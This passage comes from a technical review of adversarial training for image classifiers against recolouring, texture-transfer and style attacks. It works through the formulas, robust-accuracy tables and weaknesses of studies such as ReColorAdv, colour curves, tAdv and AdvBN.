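| High green, low blue | +16 | +6 | +13 |
| Low green, high blue | +10 | 0 | +7 |
| High green, high blue | +6 | −4 | +3 |

Halfway along the green axis, the change in red is +15 at low blue (the average of 17 and 13) and +5 at high blue (the average of 7 and 3). A fifth of the way along the blue axis, the change is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13, so the red value rises from 120 to 133. The same calculation with the corners' green and blue changes gives the new green and blue values.

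### Limits on the recolouring

The attack puts each colour coordinate on a scale from 0 to 1 and limits how far it may move. In RGB the limit is 0.1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, three times the usual L-infinity budget. In CIELUV it is 0.06. Lightness runs from 0 to 100, so it can change by 6, enough to take a mid-grey with RGB values of 119 to about 134. For the two colour axes, Laidlaw and Feizi state a limit of 3 units, but each axis has a range of 200, so their scaling formula gives 12, and the colour budget may be four times what they state. The attack only has to enforce these limits at the grid points, because the change to any other colour is an average of the changes at eight grid points and therefore stays within the limits.

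A second term discourages the attack from treating similar colours very differently. The full search is

$$\min_f\; L_{\text{adv}}(f,x)+\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2$$

where g_j is a grid point, N(j) is the set of its neighbours and λ is 0.05. The sum is zero when all colours shift by the same amount, and it grows when neighbouring colours move apart. Because this is a penalty and not a limit, the attack can still make an uneven change if that misleads the classifier enough to be worth it. L_adv is the lead of the correct label's score over the best wrong one, and it is zero once a wrong label is ahead. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would reward correct answers.)

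The search uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that here moves each number by roughly 0.001 per step, so going from no change to the CIELUV limit takes about 60 steps. With 300 steps, the attack reduced an undefended ResNet-32's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0% in CIELUV and to 5.9% in RGB. The L-infinity attack reduced it to zero. The conference reviewers of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper noticed that ReColorAdv was the weaker attack, and one thought its less visible changes might make up for this.

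### Training on ReColorAdv alone

Laidlaw and Feizi started from an ordinary ResNet-32 and trained it for another 50 epochs. Each batch held 500 images, half original and half attacked. They ran 100 search steps for each attacked image in training, compared with seven in Mądry and colleagues' recipe, and 300 in testing. They trained a separate network for each of three attacks and for each combination of them. The attacks were ReColorAdv in CIELUV, L-infinity noise with a budget of 8, and StAdv, a spatial attack that moves each pixel a short distance along a smooth flow.

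The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with attack success rates worked out from it in brackets.

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv (RGB) | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 5.9 (93.6) | 3.0 (96.7) | 0.0 (100) | 0.9 (99.0) |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 43.5 (51.0) | 45.8 (48.4) | 5.7 (93.6) | 3.6 (95.9) |
| L-infinity | 84.8 | 74.9 (11.7) | 50.6 (40.3) | 30.6 (63.9) | 16.0 (81.1) |
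| Spatial | 82.7 | 16.9 (79.6) | 8.0 (90.3) | 0.5 (99.4) | 26.2 (68.3) |

Training on ReColorAdv raises accuracy under ReColorAdv from 3.0% to 45.8%. The network does nearly as well against the RGB version, which was not used in training, so it has learned more than the details of one colour space. It gains almost no robustness to the other two families of attack, with 5.7% accuracy under L-infinity noise and 3.6% under spatial warping.

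Training on L-infinity attacks protects against recolouring better than training on recoloured images does. The L-infinity-trained network scores 50.6% under ReColorAdv, about five points more than the ReColorAdv-trained network, even though its clean accuracy is four points lower. Each row describes a single network, so chance in training could explain part of this gap. Chance can hardly explain the gap under the RGB version, where the L-infinity-trained network scores 74.9% and the ReColorAdv-trained network 43.5%. The L-infinity-trained network also scores higher when the test search is shortened to 100 steps (55.4% against 50.2%).

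Laidlaw and Feizi say these two attacks overlap because both change pixels in place, whereas the spatial attack moves them. That fits the weak results of spatial training in the other columns, but it does not explain why the transfer is one-sided.

The result is also the opposite of what Hsiung and colleagues found for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, where L-infinity training left a network more fragile than one with no defence. The size of the changes may matter, since ReColorAdv moves colours by two or three times the L-infinity budget, while a hue shift can move them by twenty times as much.

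### Training on combined attacks

One might expect a network that faces several attacks to need training on all of them at once. Combining attacks can also produce pictures that none of them can produce alone, as Laidlaw and Feizi prove for recolouring and pixel noise. Suppose two grey pixels both have a value of 200, recolouring may darken the picture by up to 10%, and pixel noise may change each pixel's value by up to 8. The combined attack can darken both pixels to 180 and then add 8 to one of them, giving 188 and 180. Pixel noise alone cannot lower a pixel from 200 to 180, and recolouring always gives equal pixels the same new value.

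The next table gives robust accuracy for the networks trained on combinations of attacks, with the L-infinity-trained network for comparison. R stands for ReColorAdv, L for L-infinity noise and S for spatial warping.

| Training | Clean | R | L | S | R+L | R+S | S+L | R+S+L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L only | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| R+S | 89.5 | 23.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
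| R+L | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| S+L | 82.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| R+S+L | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Including ReColorAdv in the mixture made the networks worse, even against ReColorAdv. The network trained on recolouring and pixel noise together scores 19.5% under recolouring, less than half the score from training on either attack alone. Against the combination of the two attacks, it scores 5.2%, while the L-infinity-trained network scores 8.9%. Spatial warping and pixel noise, by contrast, combine fairly well. The network trained on those two scores 35.4% under pixel noise, more than the network trained on pixel noise alone, and 42.7% under recolouring.

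The likely reason is that the search for adversarial images during training was weak. Laidlaw and Feizi repeated their tests with 100 steps, the number used in training. Under pixel noise, the network trained on recolouring plus noise scores 21.4% with 100 steps and 7.5% with 300, while the network trained on noise alone hardly changes (32.2% and 30.6%). Much of what the first network learned was therefore how to make a 100-step search fail. The three networks trained with ReColorAdv in the mixture also have high clean accuracy, between 88.5% and 89.5%, which suggests that many of their training images were not very damaging.

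Laidlaw and Feizi suspect that combined attacks need more steps because they have more parameters to adjust. Their search adjusts the strengths of all the parts at once, which Hsiung and colleagues later found much weaker than searching one part at a time. ResNet-32 is also a small network and may lack the capacity to resist several attacks.

Even 300 steps were not always enough in testing. The network trained on recolouring plus noise scores 2.7% under spatial warping alone, but 4.6% when the attacker can also use the other two attacks. An attacker with more options should never do worse, because it can leave the extra ones unused, so the true figure for the full combination must be 2.7% or lower. The combined columns are upper bounds, and the small differences between their entries are weak evidence of which training is best.

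### The TRADES row and the size of its network

In Laidlaw and Feizi's table, a network trained with TRADES on L-infinity noise only has the highest figures. Its accuracy is 84.4% on clean images, 81.3% under the RGB version of ReColorAdv, 59.2% under the CIELUV version, 53.6% under pixel noise and 26.6% under spatial warping. Combining ReColorAdv, pixel noise and warping reduces it to 5.7%. Laidlaw and Feizi call TRADES the best defence against almost all the attacks, even though it was designed for pixel noise.

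The networks being compared differ in architecture as well as training method. The captions of two of the paper's figures describe the TRADES network as a WideResNet, while the other rows use a ResNet-32. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists the published TRADES model for CIFAR-10 as a WideResNet-34-10, which is much larger. It lists the same design for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8% under a 20-step pixel attack with the usual budget. The ResNet-32 trained on pixel noise scored 30.6%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the attacks differ in strength and half of the ResNet-32's training images were clean. They still suggest that a good part of the TRADES network's lead under pixel noise comes from something other than the TRADES loss.

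There is no such check for recolouring. Training a WideResNet on ReColorAdv would show whether the attack is poorly suited to training or the network was too small to learn from it. Laidlaw and Feizi also tested networks that convert every picture to grayscale first, but this did not prevent the attack.

### Colour curves

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler recolouring function, which they call Adversarial Color Enhancement. They had introduced the attack in a conference paper, *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, and added the training experiments in the longer paper of November 2020. The function is the curve that photo editors use to brighten shadows or deepen highlights. Each of the three RGB channels has its own curve, made of K straight pieces of equal width. If a colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls in the k-th piece, the curve turns it into

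$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}+\big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}$$

Here θ_i sets the steepness of piece i, and θ_sum is the total over all pieces. The sum gives the curve's rise over the pieces below x, and the last term adds the rise from the start of the current piece to x. When all the θ values are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal and leaves the picture unchanged. Dividing by θ_sum keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, whatever the attack does in between.

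Suppose the red curve has four pieces, with θ values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing each by their total, 1.25, gives rises of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A red value of 153 is 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is in the third piece. The first two pieces contribute 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The value is 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4 of the way through the third piece, which adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The result is 0.68, or 173. A darker red value of 51 is in the first, steepest piece and rises to 82. If the green and blue curves stay straight, light grey becomes slightly pink and dark grey becomes a dull red.

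The attack changes the θ values by gradient descent and clips each one to between 1/K and ε/K, so the steepest piece can be at most ε times as steep as the flattest. In training, Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces per curve, ε = 8 and 50 search steps. The three curves have 192 parameters in total, far fewer than ReColorAdv's 49,152.

The budget limits the shape of the curve and not the change in each pixel, but the formula gives a limit for the pixels too. An attacker who makes all the dark pieces as steep as possible and all the others as flat as possible can move a value by at most

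$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}-1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}+1}$$

of the full range. For ε = 8 that is 0.48, or about 122 on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to lift a value of 68 to 190. ReColorAdv in RGB can move a value by about 25 and the usual L-infinity attack by 8. Colour curves thus allow a much larger change than ReColorAdv, but with far less freedom in how to distribute it.

Restricting an attack to a separate curve for each of the three channels probably weakens it only a little. When Laidlaw and Feizi restricted the RGB version of ReColorAdv in this way, an undefended network scored 9.3%, compared with 8.2% under the unrestricted attack. Using gradients to optimise the curves matters more. On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, Zhao and colleagues found that randomly drawn curves were much less effective than optimised ones with the same ε, even with ten times as many tries.

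### Training on colour curves

Zhao and colleagues used WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, a larger network than Laidlaw and Feizi's ResNet-32. They took their undefended and L-infinity-trained networks from Mądry and colleagues. They trained a third network on colour curves for 30 epochs, kept the version with the highest clean accuracy on the first 500 test images, and tested on the other 9,500. Selecting by robust accuracy instead might have given a more robust network. The table gives robust accuracy, with attack success rates calculated from it in brackets. PGD is the usual L-infinity attack by projected gradient descent.

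| Training | Clean | PGD | Colour curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85 | 7.75 (91.9) | 7.14 (92.6) |
| L-infinity (PGD) | 86.67 | 49.60 (42.8) | 16.46 (81.0) |
| Colour curves | 87.24 | 5.51 (93.7) | 54.01 (38.1) |

Each kind of training works well against the attack used in training and poorly against the other. Curve training raises accuracy under colour curves from 7.14% to 54.01%, but the network is slightly less accurate under PGD than the undefended one. L-infinity training more than doubles accuracy under colour curves, but the attack still succeeds on four out of five images the network had classified correctly.

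The PGD attack in this experiment was rather weak. It left the undefended network with 7.75% accuracy, whereas the pixel attacks used by Laidlaw and Feizi and by Hsiung and colleagues reduced their undefended networks to zero. A stronger attack would probably lower the whole PGD column, but the gap between 49.60% and 5.51% is too large to depend on the attack's weakness.

The network trained with colour curves also had smoother feature maps in its first layer than the undefended one. Zhao and colleagues thought this might come from the even colour changes in training.

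### Larger colour budgets at test time

An attacker need not keep to the budget used in training, so Zhao and colleagues attacked the curve-trained network with other values of ε, other numbers of pieces and other numbers of search steps. With the number of pieces fixed, the network was more accurate when ε was smaller than in training and less accurate when it was larger. More pieces also lowered its accuracy, because they let the attack distinguish more finely between similar values.

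The adversarially trained network scored far above 7.14%, the undefended network's score at the training budget, at every setting tested. This comparison probably understates the defence's benefit at larger budgets, where the undefended network would score even lower, and overstates it at smaller budgets, where the undefended network would score higher.

Raising ε is an easier test than using an attack that recolours images in a different way. By the formula above, doubling ε from 8 to 16 raises the largest possible change in a colour value by only about a quarter, from 122 to 153. Curves also have to rise from black to white whatever their budget, so training on many steep curves may prepare a network for steeper ones.

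### Testing the same network on other recolouring attacks

The later journal version of the study, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2023), includes such a test and renames the attack Adversarial Color Filter. The undefended network's clean accuracy is now 95.6% instead of 95.85%, and the other original figures are the same after rounding. The results table adds two attacks, ReColorAdv and ColorFool.

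*ColorFool* (2019) describes an attack that shifts the two colour channels of the Lab colour space, which is related to CIELUV, and leaves lightness unchanged. The attack chooses the shifts at random but restricts them in regions where people would notice odd colours, such as skin. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Colour curves | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
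| Ordinary | 95.6 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity | 86.7 | 16.5 | 0.7 | 20.1 |
| Colour curves | 87.2 | 54.0 | 42.4 | 8.5 |

The robustness gained from curve training carries over well to ColorFool, where accuracy rises from 7.4% to 42.4%, but only slightly to ReColorAdv. All three attacks recolour the picture, so robustness to one attack does not guarantee robustness to others of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to ColorFool altering colours fairly evenly over large areas, as colour curves do, while ReColorAdv makes more local changes and seems to rely more on brightness than on colour.

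L-infinity training shows the opposite pattern. It gives the best result against ReColorAdv, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's study, but against ColorFool the trained network does worse than the undefended one. This agrees with Hsiung and colleagues' finding that L-infinity training makes networks more sensitive to large, uniform colour shifts. Whether a network counts as robust to recolouring therefore depends on which recolouring attack is used.

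The L-infinity-trained network scores 20.1% under ReColorAdv here and 50.6% in Laidlaw and Feizi's table, although the network here is larger. A larger attack budget could explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues gave ReColorAdv a CIELUV limit of 0.18 when comparing attacks on ImageNet-style photographs, three times the original 0.06. The undefended network also scores lower here, 0.2% instead of 3.0%, which suggests a stronger attack. If they used a similar limit on CIFAR-10, the protection that L-infinity training gives against recolouring shrinks quickly as the budget grows.

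The attacks also differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues tuned four colour attacks to be about equally effective against networks that the attacker could not inspect, then asked online workers which of two altered pictures they would rather share on social media. The workers preferred ReColorAdv's picture to the colour curve's 67.1% of the time, and the colour curve's to ColorFool's 60.1% of the time. ReColorAdv, the attack that curve training handles worst, is thus also less conspicuous than the colour curve and ColorFool, which curve training handles well.

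### Newer training on colour attacks

Later work has mostly moved to other tasks or to mixtures of attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai et al., 2025) trains a classifier to resist several attacks one after another, including recolouring. Zimmerli and colleagues tested networks on photographs overlaid with coloured polygon patterns. The network trained on the most varied patterns and two colour schemes beat the other fine-tuned networks by 18% on patterns that were new in every respect, including colour.

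Watanabe and colleagues designed ChromaGuard, a form of adversarial training for robot arms, to preserve the colour information that a task may depend on. A real robot trained this way completed 97.5% of colour-dependent tasks in normal light and 92.5% under attack.

A result from face recognition is less encouraging. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked the component that tells a live face from a printed photograph. Their attack, AdvColor, lights the print with a coloured lamp. To choose the colour, it simulates the light digitally by converting the photograph to grey and multiplying the grey value by separate factors for red, green and blue. It then searches over these three factors, using only the system's decision to accept or reject the face. In the best physical conditions, 96% of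 the illuminated prints passed as live faces, compared with 7% of prints in ordinary light.

Cao and colleagues then trained a defence, ColorAT. Each training step finds the single colour filter that causes the most errors across a batch of images, then trains the model on the batch with that filter applied. On images in five randomly chosen colours, the trained model made errors on 19%, compared with 51% for a model trained on pixel attacks and 40% for the best of the other defences they trained. However, 85% of attacks using AdvColor's own search still succeeded.

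Using a single filter per batch may be part of the problem, because the colour that does the most harm on average isn't necessarily the worst one for any particular face. The defended model's error rate was 19% with random colours, but an attacker searching over only three numbers raised it to 85%, so a test with random colours can greatly understate how vulnerable a model is.

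## Training on texture transfer and changes of style

Researchers have trained far fewer classifiers on texture and style attacks than on colour shifts, and almost all the direct evidence comes from one small experiment. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) trained one CIFAR-10 network on transferred textures and another on changes of style. Training cut the texture attack's success rate from 100% to 66% and the style attack's from 100% to 73%. Neither network became much more robust to the attack used to train the other.

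### How tAdv transfers a texture

Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack, tAdv, takes texture from a second photograph, usually one of the class the attacker wants the classifier to predict. To measure texture, it runs both pictures through VGG19, a network already trained on ImageNet. Each layer of VGG19 has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly some pattern, such as a diagonal edge, appears at each place in the picture.

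A Gram matrix records which patterns occur together. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 1, 3, 3 at four positions and another has 4, 8, 4, 8. Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 4 + 8 + 12 + 24 = 48, which is the matrix entry for this pair of channels. Shuffling the positions the same way in both channels still gives 48, so the entry doesn't depend on where the patterns are. Gram matrices therefore describe texture well but shape poorly.

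tAdv compares channels from two neighbouring layers, which Bhattad and colleagues found gave more natural pictures than comparing channels within one layer:

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I)=\sum_p f_{i,p}^{m}(I)\; U\!f_{j,p}^{n}(I)$$

Here f is the value of a channel at position p, and U enlarges the coarser grid of layer n to match layer m. The attack then minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{ij}\frac{\big\|G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)-G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_t)\big\|^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)\big)}+\beta J_{\text{adv}}$$

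I_v is the image under attack, I_t is the source of the texture, and C is the number of channels in layer n. J_adv falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong label the attacker chose. The weights α and β are usually 250 and 0.001.

The search changes the pixels directly, with no limit on the size of the change and no term to protect the picture's content. Stopping after 14 small steps keeps the object recognisable. The results looked most natural when the source was the picture of the target class whose VGG19 features were nearest to the original's. At the usual settings, the largest change to any value averaged about 0.20 of the full range, or 50 on the 0-to-255 scale.

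The attack produced the chosen label in 98.0% of attempts on an ImageNet ResNet-50. When Bhattad and colleagues removed the classifier term (β = 0) and relied on texture alone, it succeeded 25.0% of the time. Raising the texture weight α to 500 increased this to 99.6%, but that figure may be a copying error, because the results for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 are identical at every texture weight from 500 upwards.

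### Changing the mean and spread of each channel

Xu and colleagues define style differently. Their attack encodes an image into channels with the early layers of VGG-19, changes each channel's mean and standard deviation, and uses a decoder to turn the result back into an image. They trained the decoder on pairs of images of the same class, giving the channels of one image the means and standard deviations of the other. They reasoned that two images of the same class differ mainly in style.

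If B is the value at one position in channel c and μ_c is the channel's mean, the attack replaces B with

$$e^{\tau_c^{\sigma}}(B-\mu_c)+e^{\tau_c^{\mu}}\mu_c$$

The attacker chooses the two τ values for each channel, and neither may exceed ln 1.5 in absolute value. The attack can therefore multiply each mean and each standard deviation by any factor from 2/3 to 1.5. The next table shows the effect on the two channels from the Gram matrix example. In channel 1, the attack multiplies the mean by 1.5 and the standard deviation by 0.8. In channel 2, it multiplies the mean by 2/3 and the standard deviation by 1.5.

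| | Values before | Mean | Standard deviation | New mean | New standard deviation | Values after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2, 2.2, 3.8, 3.8 |
| Channel 2 | 4, 8, 4, 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1, 7, 1, 7 |

Channel 1 is still stronger at the last two positions, and channel 2 still alternates. The picture keeps its layout, but the overall strength and contrast of each pattern change. When people saw a picture altered this way beside its original for three seconds, they picked the altered one as more realistic 41.9% of the time.

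The attack mostly alters colours when the encoder is shallow, but also alters textures and outlines when it is deeper. Xu and colleagues used a shallow encoder for CIFAR-10, so their style attack on that dataset may be closer to recolouring than to texture transfer.

### How networks trained on pixel noise respond

Xu and colleagues also attacked published defences designed for pixel noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Decoder only" means the picture went through the encoder and decoder without any attack.

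| Defence | Data | No attack | Pixel attack | Decoder only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| Adaption | SVHN | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |
| Feature denoising | ImageNet | 51.25 | 12.50 | 54.00 | 1.25 |

All four defences fail almost completely against the style attack. Passing the pictures through the decoder alone hardly affects accuracy, so the decoder doesn't cause these failures, but it does change the pixels a good deal. In the tests on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the largest pixel change averaged 48 on the 0-to-255 scale with the decoder alone and 69 with the attack, both far above the limit of 8 used in training.

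Pixel training seems to help more against tAdv. Bhattad and colleagues made texture images that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on two ResNet-152 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. The images fooled the normally trained network 10.9% of the time and the adversarially trained one 2.1%, rising to 22.3% and 6.9% at the strongest texture setting. Images from their colouring attack fooled the two networks about equally often. This was a mild test, because the attacks did not target the defended network itself.

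### Training on textures and styles

Xu and colleagues report a cross-attack experiment, which they call preliminary, in an appendix to their paper. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of three attacks: their own style attack, L-infinity noise, and a texture attack based on tAdv that took the texture from a random training image. They tested each network on 1,000 images with these attacks and with Hosseini and Poovendran's random search over hue and saturation.

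They report attack success rates, given here in brackets after the robust accuracies calculated from them.

| Training | Clean | Texture transfer | Style | Hue and saturation | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 0.0 (100) | 0.0 (100) | 34.8 (62.2) | 0.4 (99.6) |
| Texture transfer | 76.9 | 26.0 (66.2) | 3.3 (95.7) | 23.1 (69.9) | 28.8 (62.5) |
| Style | 82.4 | 6.0 (92.7) | 22.0 (73.3) | 42.6 (48.3) | 6.0 (92.7) |
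| Pixel noise | 78.1 | 16.6 (78.8) | 4.7 (94.0) | 27.3 (65.1) | 43.6 (44.2) |

Training on textures raises accuracy under the texture attack from zero to 26.0% but lowers clean accuracy by 15 points. Training on styles raises accuracy under the style attack from zero to 22.0% and lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points. These gains are modest compared with that from training on colour curves, which raised a larger network's accuracy under the colour-curve attack from 7% to 54%.

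Texture training also protects against pixel noise, and pixel training gives some protection against textures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two attacks share part of their search space. This is plausible because tAdv adjusts individual pixels and its changes are mostly fine-grained. Their settings may have added to the overlap. They report an "adversarial weight" of 500. If this is the weight on the classifier term, the attack was closer to unrestricted pixel noise than to texture transfer, but it may instead be the texture weight, which Bhattad and colleagues also set to 500.

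The pixel-noise column looks better than it would in most studies because Xu and colleagues trained with the usual budget of 8 but tested with a budget of 4. The 28.8% and 43.6% are therefore not comparable with results tested at 8.

Under hue and saturation shifts, the style-trained network beats the ordinary network by almost eight points, despite its lower clean accuracy. The robustness probably transfers because changing the channel means mostly alters the background and overall colour. However, the hue search made only 100 tries per image. Hosseini and Poovendran's search of up to 1,000 tries succeeded about 94% of the time against an undefended network, compared with 62.2% here. A longer search would probably lower every accuracy in the column.

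Texture training instead raises the hue attack's success rate, from 62.2% to 69.9%. Pixel training raises it less, to 65.1%. This smaller rise could be chance with only 1,000 test images, but it agrees with the larger studies in which L-infinity training made networks more fragile under hue shifts.

### Longer searches and deeper networks

Xu and colleagues varied the length of the training search and the size of the network, but they always ran the style attack for 2,000 steps in testing.

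| Network | Training steps | Clean | Style attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 200 | 81.9 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 400 | 82.4 | 73.3 |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 200 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-28 | 200 | 84.5 | 66.4 |

Longer searches help up to about 200 steps. Their benefit may be larger than the table shows, because Xu and colleagues saved computation by training for only 25 epochs when they used 200 or more steps, and for 100 epochs otherwise. The deeper network improves on both measures, and its robust accuracy works out at 28.4%, compared with 21.5% for the ResNet-18 with the same search. The ResNet-18 was therefore probably too small to benefit fully from style training. There is no similar comparison for texture training.

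### Searching for harmful styles inside the network

Training doesn't need the decoder, which takes a lot of computation. In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced AdvBN, which changes the means and standard deviations of channels inside the classifier and trains the later layers on the altered features. Its search takes six steps and may multiply each statistic by anything from −0.1 to 2.1, a much wider range than Xu and colleagues allowed. The statistics and the changes to them are shared across a batch of 256 images, so the search finds a style that is harmful on average, not the worst one for each image.

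Shu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 in this way for 20 epochs, and its clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.0%. They kept separate normalisation statistics for ordinary and altered features, which helps protect accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy on three altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. In Stylized-ImageNet, each photograph has the colours and textures of a random painting.

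| Training | Stylized-ImageNet | Instagram filters | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 67.2 | 24.1 |
| Pixel noise | 9.1 | 68.2 | 25.3 |
| Random paintings | 10.4 | 68.5 | 26.9 |
| AdvBN | 11.9 | 69.5 | 27.9 |

AdvBN leads in every column, but by small margins. When Shu and colleagues moved it to a deeper layer and added AutoAugment, a fixed set of ordinary image changes, its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose to 19.5%, compared with 8.2% for AutoAugment alone. The 10.4% for random paintings is surprisingly low for a network trained on such pictures. AdvBN's lead over that network is therefore doubtful evidence that searching for harmful styles works better than drawing them at random.

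These are fixed collections of pictures, and nobody had searched for changes to them that would fool this particular network. The results show better recognition of unfamiliar styles, which is weaker than robustness to a style attack. Later work on adversarial styles has had similar aims. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a method that pushes the channel statistics in each block of a network towards a randomly chosen wrong label, to improve the network's performance on pictures from new sources.

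Stylized Adversarial Training, despite its name, trains a network on pixel noise guided by texture. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) used Gram matrices to push each training image towards the texture of another class, but kept every change within the usual L-infinity budget of 8. Their WideResNet scored 93.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 71.8% under the strongest pixel attack they tried. The second figure is high enough that it needs checking with AutoAttack, under which Hsiung and colleagues' L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 scored 49.2%. When Naseer and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, the texture term gave less robustness than either the content term or the ordinary classification loss. They did not test the network on texture transfer or on a search over colours.

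### Training on random styles

Training on images restyled with randomly chosen paintings takes less computation and is much more common. The usual method gives each channel the mean and standard deviation it has in the painting. If the painting's values for channel 1 in the earlier example were 5 and 0.5, the channel would become 4.5, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5. This training doesn't search for the painting that causes the most errors, so success on these images is only weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who does. The method became popular as a way to make networks rely more on shape.

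The effect on accuracy for ordinary photographs varies. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with some of the images repainted. Clean accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.9%, and accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 48.8% to 62.3%. Random changes of colour and geometry from a standard toolkit did better on both, at 81.9% and 65.9%. The researchers did not test attacks.

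Several studies have tested such networks on small pixel changes, with mixed results:

- *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet withstood pixel attacks better than one trained on ImageNet alone. The attack had only three steps.
- *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) used attacks designed to mislead edge detectors. Training on stylised images helped against attacks that suppress or create edges, but cost six points of accuracy against another edge attack.
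- Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Training on repainted scenes improved the share of accuracy that survived a one-step pixel attack by up to 58%.

The last result is weaker than it looks because the one-step search missed harmful changes. Against one of the two network designs, larger budgets for an attack aimed at a chosen label did less damage than small ones, which should be impossible with a thorough search. The repainting also lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions on a second dataset, PASCAL Context, from 52.3% to 39.9%. The overlap fell by about 20 points for sheep and about two for bicycles, presumably because recognising a sheep depends more on its wool than recognising a bicycle depends on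 its surface.

None of these studies attacked the trained networks with an optimised texture, so it is unknown whether training with random paintings protects against tAdv. tAdv would be the obvious test of a network trained to ignore texture.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

Xu and colleagues' 2020 experiment was small and used 32-by-32 images, and no later study appears to have repeated it. Bhattad and colleagues did not train a network on tAdv images. Xu and colleagues used a version of tAdv that takes texture from a random picture, and Bhattad and colleagues found that this gave more visible artefacts than using a well-matched picture. No one has tried training on well-matched textures, or on ImageNet photographs large enough to show fine texture.

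Broader comparisons of attacks leave texture out. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks and tested them on eight attacks, including fog, snow and warping, but none that transfers texture or style.

Nobody appears to have tested a texture-trained or style-trained classifier on ReColorAdv, colour curves, spatial warping or AutoAttack. The studies that trained on hue shifts, ReColorAdv and colour curves also did not attack their networks with tAdv or with changes to channel statistics. Running the style attack on a composite-trained network would be an easy first test. Style training gave some protection against hue shifts, and the test would show whether training on hue shifts gives any protection against changes of style.

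## Training on images edited by a generative model

A generative model can change many aspects of a picture, from the camera angle and the furniture in a room to the grain of the wallpaper, whereas hue shifts, recolouring functions and texture transfer each change only one. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, introduced generator-based training, which trains a classifier on such edits. Their network also withstood a good share of attacks by pixel noise, warping and recolouring, although it had trained on none of them. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) had run a similar experiment in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* and found some transfer to warping but almost no protection against pixel noise.

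### Searching a generator's inputs

A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. It has learned from photographs, so its pictures look like photographs. An attack can search over codes instead of pixels:

$$\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le r} L\big(F(G(z+\lambda)),\,y\big)$$

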